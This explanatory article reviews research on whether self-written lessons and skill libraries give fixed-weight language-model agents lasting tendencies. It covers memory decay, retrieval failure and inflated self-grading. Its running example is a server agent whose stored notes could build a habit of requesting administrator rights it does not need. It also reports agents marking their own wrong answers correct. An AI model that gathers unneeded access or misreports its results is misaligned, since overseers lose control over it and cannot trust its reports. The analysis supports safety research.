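# How Far Stored Lessons Steer Language-Model Agents: The Skeptical Case and Its Limits

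## What is a stored lesson, and what would make it a disposition?

A language-model agent is a language model that software called a harness runs in a loop. The model outputs an action, such as a command or a web search, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as text for its next output. The harness controls what text the model receives, which is called its context. The model's weights, the numerical parameters set by training, stay fixed while the agent works, so an agent with no other means of learning starts each task with nothing learned from earlier ones.

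Many agents now keep written records of past tasks and read them before starting new ones. Some researchers think these records could together give an agent a stable tendency that nobody trained into the model, such as a habit of acquiring access or influence. Others think the records are too easily lost or ignored for that.

### How an agent with fixed weights learns

*Memento-Skills* (2026) describes an agent of the same name whose loop has five steps. The agent receives a task, reads an item from its library (everything it has stored), acts with that item in its context, gets feedback on the result, and writes something back. Commercial coding agents do much the same. Claude Code begins every session with a fresh context. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, it saves notes for itself on build commands, debugging and work habits, and the harness loads the first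 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file into each new session. OpenAI's *Memories* explains that once a user switches the feature on, Codex turns earlier conversations into memory files in the background and adds them to later conversations.

Suppose a company uses a coding agent to maintain its servers. On one task, the operating system blocks the agent from installing a package, and an hour passes before an engineer grants permission. The agent then saves the lesson "ask for administrator rights at the start; tasks stall without them" to its library. This is ordinary advice, but it is also a small piece of an instrumental strategy, a way of acting that serves almost any goal, because wider access helps with nearly every task.

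Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, put the arrangement in one line, here slightly shortened:

y = π([x; M(x)])

The new task is x, such as a request to update a database. M is the library, and M(x) is the part of it retrieved for this task. The brackets and semicolon mean that the harness joins x and M(x) into one context. π is the model with its weights fixed, and y is its output, either an answer or the next action. Since π never changes, a difference in y between two runs of the same task must come from M(x) or from the randomness in how models choose words.

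Retrieval is itself a matter of chance, and *Memento-Skills* has a formula that makes room for this:

P(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c)

Here μ is the probability that retrieval picks item c in situation s, p is the probability that the model takes action a with c in its context, and the sum runs over all items in the library. Suppose the harness retrieves the administrator note in 40% of tasks, and the agent asks for rights 70% of the time with the note and 10% of the time without it. The agent then asks in 34% of all tasks (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1). If the library grows until the harness retrieves the note in only 5% of tasks, the agent asks in 13%, even though the note has the same effect when it is retrieved.

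### Trajectories and lessons

A trajectory is the full record of what an agent saw and did on one task. A lesson is a short general rule that a model distils from one or more trajectories. Zhao and Wang's group call the two "raw" and "condensed" experience. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Toward Efficient Agents*, that a long record takes up context and is inefficient to search, while a rule that is too short may lack the detail a later decision needs. The model writing the lesson has to guess which details will matter.

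Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, report figures for a system that IBM ships in its products. They ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates nine everyday applications such as email and payments. The same model wrote 290 lessons from 147 trajectories, then merged near-duplicates, which left 191 guidelines, 144 of them each based on a single lesson. This merging is a mild form of consolidation, which means rewriting trajectories or older lessons into new, more general lessons.

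One of IBM's lessons came from an expense-claim assistant that had to call the submission tool twice because it first tried to submit a receipt without converting it to a format the system accepts. On a later claim, for a different employee and with a different unsupported format, the assistant retrieved the lesson, converted the file and submitted it once. This is a single production trace, but it shows the behavior that designers of such systems hope for.

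The practice took shape in 2023. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, had an agent write a reflection on each failed attempt and read it before trying the same task again; the memory usually held one to three reflections. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built an agent that plays Minecraft, stores the programs that worked, and fetches the five most relevant for each new task. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpeL*, introduced lessons that carry over from one task to another. Their agent keeps a list of rules that a model can add to, edit, upvote or downvote, and a rule is removed when its score reaches zero. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that the agent answers by searching Wikipedia, the agent succeeded 36% of the time with lessons alone and 31% with trajectories (records of past attempts) alone. In the simulated household ALFWorld, it succeeded 50%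 of the time with lessons alone and 55% with trajectories alone. Many newer systems store skills, which are documents containing a name, a description and a procedure, and the agent opens a skill when it judges it relevant. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes a line of work that treats these documents as the trainable part of an otherwise frozen agent.

### Four steps from note to action

The administrator note can alter what the agent does next month only if the agent writes it soundly, which means that the note gives specific advice, includes the conditions for applying it, and keeps both through later rewriting. If a consolidation pass turns it into "prepare the environment before starting", the agent has no advice about rights left to act on. A note that is sound in this sense can still be wrong. Perhaps the original task stalled only because the agent chose the wrong directory, in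 which case the note is bad advice that a model can act on.

The agent must then find the note. At the start of a session, Claude Code loads the index file only up to a limit and does not load the separate topic files. The agent sees the rest only if it opens the files itself.

A note in the context affects what the model does only if the model follows it and nothing else outweighs it. For example, the user may have written "work without elevated rights", the task may clearly not need them, or training may have made the model prefer to request as little access as possible. Anthropic's page describes stored notes as "context, not enforced configuration" and directs users who need a firm block to a different mechanism.

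When an agent does not ask for rights, its behavior alone doesn't show whether the model ignored the note or gave more weight to something else. One way to find out is to remove the competing consideration and run the task again. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) use a similar method in *Your Agents Are Aging Too* to diagnose why agents forget facts. They first replace the agent's retrieval with a perfect version that always returns the relevant stored items. If the answers improve, retrieval was at fault. They then give the model the original records, and any remaining error lies in how the model uses what it reads. Their stages of writing, retrieval and utilization match the first three steps here, but they have no stage for outweighing, probably because a factual question seldom gives a model reason to set the right answer aside.

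### Steering and benefit

Steering is a change in the agent's behavior caused by the text of a stored item. Benefit is an increase in task success compared with the same agent without memory. Either can occur without the other.

Jayaram and colleagues found that a stored lesson could steer an agent into failing a task it had passed without memory. The lesson was to read long lists page by page until a page returned fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the application returned five items at a time, so the agent took the first page for the last one and stopped. The lesson had strong support in the library because many episodes had produced it, but the system had no measure of whether it was right.

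The opposite has also been observed. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, deleting an agent's lessons lowered its success, but scrambling their text had little effect. Success rates are therefore weak evidence about steering. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) offers a finer measure that compares answers to the same question with and without retrieved memories. It counts memory as beneficial if the answer improved, harmful if it got worse, neutral if it changed without becoming more or less correct, and ignored if it stayed the same. Even this shows only that having a memory made a difference, and showing that its wording mattered requires changing the wording.

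Some results on benefit do suggest that stored lessons steer the agent. Jayaram and colleagues raised DeepSeek-V3.2's task success rate from 79.8% to 89.3% by putting all 191 guidelines into its context, while a digest of twelve raised it only to 82.7%. The simplest explanation is that the model used particular guidelines that the digest left out.

### Four tests for a disposition

A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across many tasks, including tasks unlike those it came from. A note that steers one action falls well short of that. The four tests below are this reference's own criteria for when stored lessons have produced a disposition.

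1. Content: changing the text changes the conduct. If someone swaps the administrator note for its opposite, or for an unrelated note of the same length, the requests for rights should fall away.
2. Breadth: the conduct appears in unlike tasks. An agent that learned to ask for rights while installing software should also reach for wider access when it is, say, sorting a calendar.
3. Persistence: the conduct outlasts rewriting and library growth. It should still be there after several rounds of consolidation and hundreds of new entries.
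4. Resistance: the conduct holds against contrary evidence, instructions or trained values. An agent that drops the habit the first time a user objects was following a suggestion.

The closest criterion in the literature comes from *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which counts an update as self-evolution only if it has a "persistent, policy-changing effect", and excludes transient instruction-following. The update must also draw on the agent's own trajectories or feedback and aim to improve its future performance, but it need not carry over to different kinds of tasks or hold up against opposition.

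A note that passes only the content test works like any other line of instructions. Resistance is the hardest of the four to judge. Human habits also give way under enough pressure, so a fair test must measure how much pressure it takes to change the behavior. An agent may also never encounter evidence against its lesson. If it always asks for rights at the start, it never sees a task go smoothly without them, so it will not learn otherwise from its own trajectories.

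Behavior that fails some of these tests can still do harm. An agent that asks for administrator rights on every task for a month, and gets them, has collected a lot of access, even if a user could have stopped the requests with one sentence.

### Why a disposition would belong to model and library together

A text lesson acts only while it is in the context. Without M(x) in the formula, the same model goes back to what it did before on the same task. A tendency that training has built into the weights still shows up when the library is empty. So if stored lessons did produce a disposition, it would belong to the combination of the model and the library it reads, not to the model alone. Zhu and colleagues make the general point when they describe a deployed agent as a harness, a model coupled with a memory pipeline, whose effective state keeps changing although the weights do not.

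Changing the model while keeping the library can matter a lot. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, gave two small models the same histories, had each write notes, and let each read the other's. Accuracy rose by 9.91 percentage points in one direction of the swap and fell by 13.28 in the other, compared with a model reading its own notes. When the models had to store facts in a fixed format, the swap made almost no difference. This evidence is indirect because the questions tested recall, not conduct, but lessons are free text and so closer to the notes than to the fixed format.

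Other results show that libraries can remain useful when moved to a different agent or model. In the Minecraft work of Wang and colleagues, another agent, AutoGPT, failed every attempt at four new tasks on its own but succeeded in four of twelve attempts with Voyager's library. Both agents ran on GPT-4, so only the harness had changed. *Learning on the Job* cites two systems whose developers report that skills built with one model keep some value for others. Goyal and Ray note that a store may build up over years while the models around it change much sooner, and that a new model often inherits the old store. A disposition that depended on the library could disappear in such an upgrade, or it could pass to a model that had no part in forming it.

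### The claim and the doubt

The accumulation claim is that lessons like the administrator note can pile up and reinforce one another until the agent routinely seeks access. Seth Herd and Alex Mallen have each argued for a form of it. This could happen without any change to the weights, because a library that the agent reads in every session could shape its behavior as training otherwise would.

Skeptics argue that stored lessons too often fail to affect what agents do, because agents miss, ignore or override many of them and spoil others by rewriting them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that in some cases this rewriting leaves agents performing worse than they would with no memory. The remaining lessons must still influence a model that already has preferences from training about how much access to ask for.

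## Do the lessons that agents write for themselves stay accurate?

Lessons that agents write for themselves often do not stay accurate. A lesson can start out accurate and get worse as a model keeps rewriting it, and some agents end up doing no better than they would with an empty library. The most detailed evidence comes from *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, by Dylan Zhang, Yanshan Lin and colleagues. Its main tests were set up in the memory's favor. The lessons were written from trajectories that were successful or came with correct solutions, and at evaluation the agent saw the whole library in its context, so failed retrieval could not explain a bad result.

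### Benefit rises, then falls

In one experiment, a lesson-writing model received the same trajectories in three ways. In the one-pass version, it read the whole pool and wrote the library once. In the grouped version, it did this separately for each type of task and joined the results. In the streaming version, it updated the library batch by batch, as an agent in daily use would have to. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, success rates were 17 to 38 points lower with streaming than with one pass. Because the trajectories were the same, the repeated rewriting must have caused the drop.

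Streaming often helped at first. On ScienceWorld, a simulation of simple science experiments, scores peaked after about 20 steps and then declined through step 100, in some cases to below the score without memory. On WebShop, a simulated online store, an agent scored 0.64 with lessons from 8 examples and 0.20 with lessons from 128, the same as with no memory.

A good starting library did not prevent the decline. GPT-5.4 wrote a library of ten general insights from 768 ALFWorld trajectories, and the much smaller GPT-5-nano then revised it 200 times. The largest of the three Qwen models that used the library completed 41 of 48 test tasks with the original insights and 22 with the final version, compared with 19 without memory. Because a weaker model made the revisions, the result doesn't show what would happen if a strong model revised its own insights.

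To study this question, Zhang and colleagues built ARC-AGI Stream, a series of puzzles in which the solver sees pairs of colored grids and has to work out the rule that turns one into the other. The puzzles fall into six families according to which objects the rule picks out, so the researchers knew which puzzles belonged together. After each batch, the model can retain a puzzle with its solution, delete a stored entry, or consolidate several puzzles into a lesson.

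GPT-5.4 had solved 19 of these puzzles without memory. The researchers then ran the same 19 through ten rounds of consolidation, with correct solutions supplied, and afterward the model solved only 10 (about 53%). With a library written in one pass, it solved 18. The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the body gives roughly that figure as the success rate.

Testing a model only on problems it has already solved makes its accuracy without memory look better than it is, because it would probably miss some on a second attempt without memory. When the researchers repeated the experiment ten times, accuracy averaged 70.0% with one-pass libraries and 55.8% with streamed ones. They also tried a wider set of 33 puzzles that the model could solve without memory at least half the time. Over ten runs, its accuracy on these was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one epoch of consolidation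 (one pass through the puzzles) and 38.5% after ten epochs.

The first epoch barely moved the average success rate, but it substantially changed results on individual puzzles. Without memory, the model solved each of the 33 puzzles in at least one of the ten runs. After one epoch, it never solved 11 of them, so it must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time to keep the average nearly the same. The library seems to have steered the model, making it more reliable on some puzzles and much less likely to solve others, with almost no net benefit or loss.

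Agents that manage their own memory show a similar rise and fall. OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, was tested with four models on the puzzle stream and could freely inspect, revise and delete its memory.

| Model | Accuracy without memory (%) | Best accuracy with memory (%) | Accuracy after 400 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
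| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Every model fell at least ten points from its peak. Claude Sonnet 5 still finished eight points above its no-memory score, although the paper's caption says every model ended at or below that score. Each score comes from 50 test puzzles, so small gaps mean little.

Long contexts do not explain the decline. Padding the prompt with thousands of other puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens, lowered the score by less than four points. A single bad design does not explain it either, because all seven published memory systems that the researchers tested declined in at least one setting. The size of the decline varied a lot. One system, ACE, ended 50 points below its peak on AppWorld with GPT-5.4-mini, while another, LangMem, lost nothing on WebShop with Claude Sonnet 5.

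### How a lesson goes wrong

One cause of inaccurate lessons is that the model groups unrelated experiences together. It has to work out which experiences belong together before it can generalize from them, and that takes time. When it could keep raw puzzles, the model needed 71 steps and 568 examples before its store covered all six puzzle families. When it had to consolidate at every step, it often merged puzzles from different families into one lesson.

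In one run, the library held a single entry after ten passes over 19 puzzles. Its recipe was to treat the largest object as a frame, erase the frame and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever was inside. The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 a new puzzle whose solution was to erase every object of one color. With the entry in its context, the model wrote code that followed the recipe and got none of the ten test grids right, compared with all ten without the entry.

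Lessons also lose the conditions under which they apply. An early version of the ALFWorld library limited its advice about desklamps to tasks that ask the agent to examine something under a lamp. After 200 revisions, 21 of the 38 entries contained the instruction to "always illuminate targets with the desklamp during planning and fetching", although only 8 of the 48 test tasks involved a lamp. The revisions had also dropped useful details, such as the fact that an agent can cool an object at the fridge without putting it inside.

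This loss could count for or against the accumulation claim. Suppose the administrator note begins as "when installing packages on this machine, ask for administrator rights first". A careless rewrite could shorten it to "prepare the environment before starting", which drops the advice about rights. It could also produce "get full access before starting any task". This is worse advice, since most tasks don't need full access, but it is closer to a disposition because it now covers unrelated tasks such as sorting a calendar.

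A benchmark would probably record both rewrites as a loss of benefit, so the falling scores that skeptics cite can't show whether a lesson has become harmless or broader. Over-general entries do accumulate. On a sequence of 15 ScienceWorld tasks, a library that consolidated all the tasks together gathered over-general entries at about five times the rate of one that started afresh for each task, and useless entries at about twenty times the rate, according to a language model's labels.

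An over-general lesson can change an agent's behavior a great deal. In one WebShop library, one of the eight workflows had the agent keep going to the next page if the first results didn't match, until a suitable item appeared. It didn't define "suitable" or set a limit. When Zhang and colleagues deleted only that workflow, page turns over 50 shopping sessions fell from 421 to 181 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 559 to 246 for GPT-5-mini. Perfect purchases rose from 7 to 14 and from 18 to 23, respectively. Each condition was run only once, but page turns fell by almost the same factor for both models.

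The third cause is overfitting to a narrow stream of tasks. When the researchers kept feeding in puzzles from one family, the library still worked on exact repeats but failed on simple variations. On ALFWorld, ACE produced a rule about a vase on a desk that ends with taking the vase from the desk, which doesn't help when the task involves a CD on a shelf. An agent that only maintains one server may write many lessons like this, and they would fail the breadth test.

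Stored lessons may also be lost when they are rewritten. In one ALFWorld run, a single update merged 50 entries into one general procedure, and the three Qwen models that used the library immediately solved between 6 and 13 fewer of their 48 tasks. A lesson's content can also disappear while its score rises. In a test of ExpeL, whose rules gain and lose votes, the top entry began as specific advice about examining one object with the help of another. After 200 updates, it had become a recommendation to prioritize actions that advance the current subgoal, and it had 99 votes because edits added votes without resetting the count. In the same way, a broad rule about access could inherit the score of the narrow one it replaced.

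### Skills written by people and skills written by agents

Lessons could fail because models are poor at using written advice or because they are poor at writing it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on both. Its benchmark has 87 tasks from areas such as finance, natural science and office work, and a program checks each result. Skills written by people and vetted by reviewers raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and harness, and every combination improved. So models can use good written procedures.

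On three of the combinations, the researchers also had agents write their own skills, and pass rates fell below those of the same agents without skills.

| Agent | No skills (%) | Self-written skills (%) | Curated skills (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

These self-written skills are not quite lessons from experience, because the session that wrote them was instructed not to solve the task. A second session then attempted the task with only those skills and no access to the first session's reasoning.

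The content of the skills also explains only part of the shortfall. In ten of the twelve trajectories that Li and colleagues sampled, the agent never opened the skill, a retrieval failure that leaves the skill's accuracy untested. In another case, the agent had already worked out a correct result but used up the run writing the skill before submitting it.

When agents did rely on their own skills, some errors were serious. In a task about a 3D scan, the agent's skill stated that the coordinates were in millimeters and included a conversion, which made the mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. The human-written skill included a warning against that assumption. Even this example is not clear-cut, because the benchmark's developers later changed the check to also accept the millimeter reading.

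The size of the effect is uncertain. In an earlier version of the benchmark, summarized in *SoK* (2026), agents with self-written skills scored only 1.3 points below agents with no skills, across 86 tasks and seven configurations. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) lists tasks that have since been added, removed or revised, so the two figures are not directly comparable, though both show a negative effect. The curated skills are also unusually good. Li and colleagues chose them from the top quarter by quality, and they rate the average publicly shared skill much lower.

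### When the agent grades its own work

An agent also needs a way to tell good lessons in its library from bad ones. In a benchmark, a program can check the answer, but in ordinary use the agent or a related model often has to judge whether an attempt succeeded. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, measured how often that judgment is too generous. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its own wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. The method for establishing the right answers differed somewhat between models, so these figures can't be used to rank them.

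A stronger judge did not solve the problem. Several models regraded Claude Haiku 4.5's stored answers. A useful judge's scores should follow the truth, and its mistakes should differ from Haiku's. GPT-5.4's scores correlated only 0.29 with the truth, and its errors correlated 0.31 with Haiku's original bias. A panel of three GPT-5.4 models was no better, and when all three agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. A checker that looked up outside evidence did far better, correlating 0.76 with the truth and only 0.05 with Haiku's bias.

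Such errors can feed on themselves, because a wrong answer that the agent trusts leads to more wrong answers. Asadolahi and colleagues describe this with a simple model. Let p be the share of trusted memories that are wrong. The agent's error rate on new tasks is then

e = e₀ + κp

where e₀ is the error rate when every trusted memory is right and κ is how strongly wrong memories raise it. The grader accepts a share ℓ of wrong answers and a share s of right ones, so the share of wrong entries among newly trusted memories is

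q = eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)s)

The team estimated e₀ = 0.32, κ = 0.38, ℓ = 0.76 and s = 0.90 for an agent that writes database queries for the BIRD benchmark. With these values, an agent that starts with only correct memories would get 32% of tasks wrong, and 28% of the entries it trusts after grading would be wrong. Using those entries in the next round would raise its error rate to 43% and the share of wrong entries to 39%. If the whole store is replaced each round, that share would settle at about 45%. In the experiment, it was 42%.

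Feedback raised errors in the library to about one and a half times the level that generous grading alone would have produced, and then they levelled off. With a large enough κ, the same equations predict that errors would grow until every trusted memory was wrong, but the measured κ was below that threshold. On this evidence, self-reinforcement through memory is real but limited, at least for query writing. Even with this many errors, the self-graded memory helped slightly, raising the share of questions the agent answered correctly from 52.4% without memory to 54.0%.

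Accuracy rose to 56.9% when the researchers added checks that need no answer key. These checks lowered the stored grade of any query that failed to run, returned nothing, or filtered on a value that did not appear in the question.

Checks like these would do little about the administrator note, because they remove lessons that lead to wrong results, and a lesson about gaining access may never lead to one. If the agent asks for rights it doesn't need and then completes the task, the task would pass both the agent's own review and an outside check of the server, and the unnecessary request would go into the library with a good grade.

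### Keeping the raw records

Zhang and colleagues removed features of the update one at a time to find out which part does the harm. In each version, GPT-5.4 worked through 400 puzzles from ARC-AGI Stream and updated its library after each puzzle. Without any memory, it scored 38.6%.

| What the model may do with its library | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2 |
| Add lessons, but not change old ones | 50.0 |
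| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0 |
| Add lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0 |
| Keep the raw solutions and write no lessons | 76.6 |

Deleting lessons helped, but rewriting them in place did harm. Hiding the old lessons from the model also helped, presumably because it could no longer build new lessons on earlier mistakes. However, hiding them hurt when the model updated its lessons after every eight puzzles instead of every one, and a model that can't see its old lessons fills the library with duplicates. No version that wrote lessons did as well as using the raw solutions, so some information is lost the first time a model summarizes.

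Another partial remedy is to update less often. The model scored 43.2% at the end of the stream when it had to consolidate after each puzzle, and 59.0% when it consolidated after every 32. A larger batch lets the model compare more examples before deciding which belong together.

The researchers also let the model choose whether to consolidate. It stored mostly raw puzzles and wrote few lessons, and over 400 steps it generally solved more puzzles than a version that had to consolidate every time. Most of the advantage came from the raw puzzles. The model did no better with only its lessons than with no memory, and it did about as well with consolidation switched off as when it could choose.

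Raw trajectories did well on ALFWorld too, where GPT-5.4-mini completed 91.1% of tasks with them, compared with 75.3% with the best of three lesson-writing systems and 51.6% without memory. Results on AppWorld were mixed. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 74% with ACE's lessons and at most 70% with trajectories. The usefulness of raw records also depends on whether the recorded attempts were correct. The 76.6% in the puzzle test came from correct solutions, whereas the query-writing agent had trouble because its stored attempts were often wrong.

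Another remedy is to change the prompt and leave the damaged library as it is. An automatic search for better prompts raised accuracy with one degraded library from 47.9% to 66.3%. The best prompt was an instruction to treat any stored strategy as a tentative hint and to work out the rule from the examples first. This recovers some benefit by reducing the lessons' influence, which would also weaken a habit like asking for access.

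Raw records preserve the circumstances in which the server agent needed administrator rights, so a model reading them has less reason to conclude that it always needs those rights. But the fixes that keep lessons accurate also weaken the skeptical argument from decay, which depends on agents continuing to rewrite their notes after every task. These fixes make lessons last longer, including any about access. The agent also has to find the right entry in a much larger library, because raw histories keep growing.

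## Do agents find and open the right lesson as the library grows?

Agents open the right stored item less often as their libraries grow. In most tests, they fail by opening nothing and seldom pick the wrong item. This is partly because of how the harness presents the library, and a harness that selects items in a separate step before the work begins can recover much of the loss. Nearly all of this evidence comes from skills that people wrote, because researchers need to know in advance which document a task calls for. Lessons that agents write themselves may be harder to find, since their names and descriptions are likely to be vaguer.

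### Two ways of finding an item

One common method ranks items by text similarity. An embedding model, a small network that turns text into a list of numbers, gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. The harness computes one list, u, for the new task and another, v, for each stored item, and compares them by the angle between them:

similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

It then puts the k highest-scoring items into the context, where the developer sets k to a number such as five. Some systems also score shared keywords. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026), for example, combines the two scores in a weighted sum. Such a method returns k items even if none is useful. It also matches on meaning, which is a poor guide to what a task will require. A request to set up a weekly backup has little in common with the administrator note, although the backup may well need administrator rights.

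The other method, progressive disclosure, leaves the choice to the model, which sees only the skills' names and short descriptions until it opens one. *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills* (2026) found that this design used less text, was more reliable and retrieved better than loading every skill in full, but took longer. Its weakness is that the agent has to decide to open a document while working on something else.

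### How often agents open a relevant skill, and how well they follow it

In *SKILL-USE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this decision. They narrowed 105,586 public skills to 79 and wrote 177 tasks for them in nine domains, such as databases, security and document processing. They kept only requirements that a strong model failed to meet without seeing the skill, so that meeting one would suggest the skill was the cause. Eight models attempted the tasks in each of two harnesses, Claude Code and Codex.

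Each run gets three measurements. Trigger, written g, is 1 if the agent opened the relevant skill and 0 if it did not. Compliance, C, is the weighted share of the skill's required steps that the agent carried out:

C = Σ wᵢφᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of requirement i, and φᵢ is 1 if the run met it and 0 otherwise. Boundary, B, uses the same formula for the skill's prohibitions, with φᵢ equal to 1 when the agent avoided the forbidden action. The combined score is

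SU = g × (0.7C + 0.3B)

An agent that opens the skill, meets 60% of the weighted requirements and respects 80% of the prohibitions scores 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.66. An agent that never opens the skill scores zero, even if it takes the right steps.

The best combination, GPT-5.5 in Claude Code, scored 0.613. Trigger rates ran from 0.324 to 0.972. Four of the models show the pattern:

| Model | Harness | Trigger | Compliance when opened | Combined score |
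|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Code | 0.972 | 0.625 | 0.613 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 0.966 | 0.490 | 0.503 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 0.940 | 0.638 | 0.597 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Codex | 0.881 | 0.626 | 0.559 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Code | 0.324 | 0.588 | 0.250 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Codex | 0.650 | 0.571 | 0.379 |
| GLM-5.1 | Claude Code | 0.324 | 0.638 | 0.267 |
| GLM-5.1 | Codex | 0.706 | 0.599 | 0.421 |

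With the same weights, GLM-5.1 opened the skill in a third of its Claude Code runs and 71% of its Codex runs. Once it had opened a skill in Claude Code, it followed the procedure as closely as Claude Opus 4.8 did. So a model that seems to neglect its library in one harness may use it often in another.

In Claude Code, four models opened the skill in fewer than half of their runs. Working backward from their average scores, which Han and colleagues do not discuss, gives a Compliance of about 0.37 in the runs where they never opened it, against 0.58 to 0.64 in the runs where they did. These agents carried out more than a third of a procedure they had not read, even though the requirements had been screened to be ones that only the skill would supply. Behavior that matches a stored lesson is therefore weak evidence that the lesson caused it. The server agent, for example, might ask for administrator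 rights even without the lesson.

In almost every kind of skill, agents avoided forbidden actions more reliably than they completed required steps. The exception was security and compliance, where the models carried out the prescribed steps reasonably well but had their lowest Boundary scores. A careful lesson about access would often combine a required step with a restriction, for example "request the rights, and never use them outside this server". On this evidence, agents would be more likely to violate the restriction than to miss the step.

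To find out how much the opening step matters, the researchers ran Codex in two ways. In one, the model saw the skill's name, a one-line description and the file path, and in the other, the harness put the whole document into the initial instructions. Preloading the document raised Trigger, most of all for models that had rarely opened skills, and the combined score rose with it. But when a model used the skill in both versions, its scores were nearly the same. Seeing the full text helped models recognize that the skill applied but did little to make them follow it more closely. Skills with abstract names, such as "tdd", gained the most, while those with telling keywords in their names gained little, and some did worse. An agent that has to open the file itself would probably miss an administrator note filed under "setup-tips" more often than one filed under "administrator-rights".

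Opening a skill did not always help. Han and colleagues paired each of 779 runs in which the agent had opened a skill with a run by the same model on the same task with no library. Where the combined score was below about 0.5, the agent with the skill completed less of the task than its partner, and above that point it completed more. They attribute the losses to agents that commit to a prescribed tool or format but don't carry it through, so that the result is neither what the skill asks for nor what the model would have produced alone. This explanation, in which the skill steers the agent without helping it, is plausible but not proven, because a run that went wrong for some unrelated reason would also leave steps undone.

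Agents also opened skills they did not need. The researchers wrote 53 tasks that shared a topic with a skill but did not call for its procedure, and gave them to six models in Claude Code. The models that used relevant skills best also tended to open irrelevant ones more often. On the nine tasks where the models behaved differently, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each opened the skill unnecessarily seven times, while GLM-5.1 did so twice. Most of the mistakes occurred when the task asked for a document about the skill's subject.

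The strongest models in this benchmark also over-use stored lessons, although the skeptical case often assumes that agents under-use them. This matters for the breadth test because a lesson about access would gain breadth through such over-use.

### What a larger library does

Han and colleagues installed 1, 10, 20 or 30 skills in Claude Code, always including the relevant one. With only that skill installed, every model opened it in most runs. The rate dropped noticeably with ten skills, especially for weaker models, and then changed little. In nearly all the additional failures, the agent opened no skill. Wrong choices stayed below a few percent and mostly involved skills with broad, overlapping descriptions.

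A range of 1 to 30 is too short to show the whole decline. *SkillBrowser* (2026) varied only the number of skill descriptions a model could see. On TheoremQA, a set of questions that require applying theorems, Qwen3.6-Plus opened the needed skill 71.2% of the time with 4 descriptions and 7.1% of the time with 512. On medical calculations, a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, opened the needed skill 76.1% of the time with 4 descriptions and 48.7% with 32, and its accuracy fell by ten points.

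The most thorough test is by Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*. They took tasks from SkillsBench, each with its human-written skills, and added up to 1,000 irrelevant skills downloaded from a public marketplace. Three open-weight models, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, attempted each task three times. Over 86 tasks the results were:

| Irrelevant skills added | Needed skills opened (%) | Runs that opened no skill (%) | Average skills opened |
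|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.5 | 9.2 | 1.72 |
| 10 | 67.8 | 13.0 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 52.9 | 27.9 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 27.6 | 50.8 | 0.66 |

When the agents did open a skill, they usually chose well. Even with 1,000 irrelevant skills installed, 76% to 89% of the skills they opened were ones the task needed, depending on the model.

Task success fell less, from 51.6% to 38.6% on the 82 tasks of the main study, but Liu and colleagues stress that agents can have a good success rate even when they no longer use the library. Their measure is also lenient, since it counts a task as solved if any of three attempts passes. The same models solved about 29% of the tasks with no skills, which is a fairer baseline. Relative to that baseline, the benefit of the library shrank from about 22 points to about 9, a loss of nearly 60%. This is close to the 63% fall in the share of needed skills that the agents opened.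 With 100 irrelevant skills, the agents still kept about nine-tenths of the benefit.

Stronger models' success rates drop less when they fail to open the skills they need. On a subset of 37 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 64.9% with only the needed skills installed and 62.2% with 1,000 others added, but the share of needed skills it opened fell from 81.3% to 30.9%.

### Why agents stop opening skills

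Liu and colleagues gave the same three models the same tasks and the same list of more than 1,000 skills, and asked them only to choose skills. The models picked 73.9% of the needed skills on average. GLM-5 picked 82.5%, though it had opened only 20.9% while working on the tasks. The agents could recognize the right skills in the long list but lost track of them when they also had to read files and plan commands.

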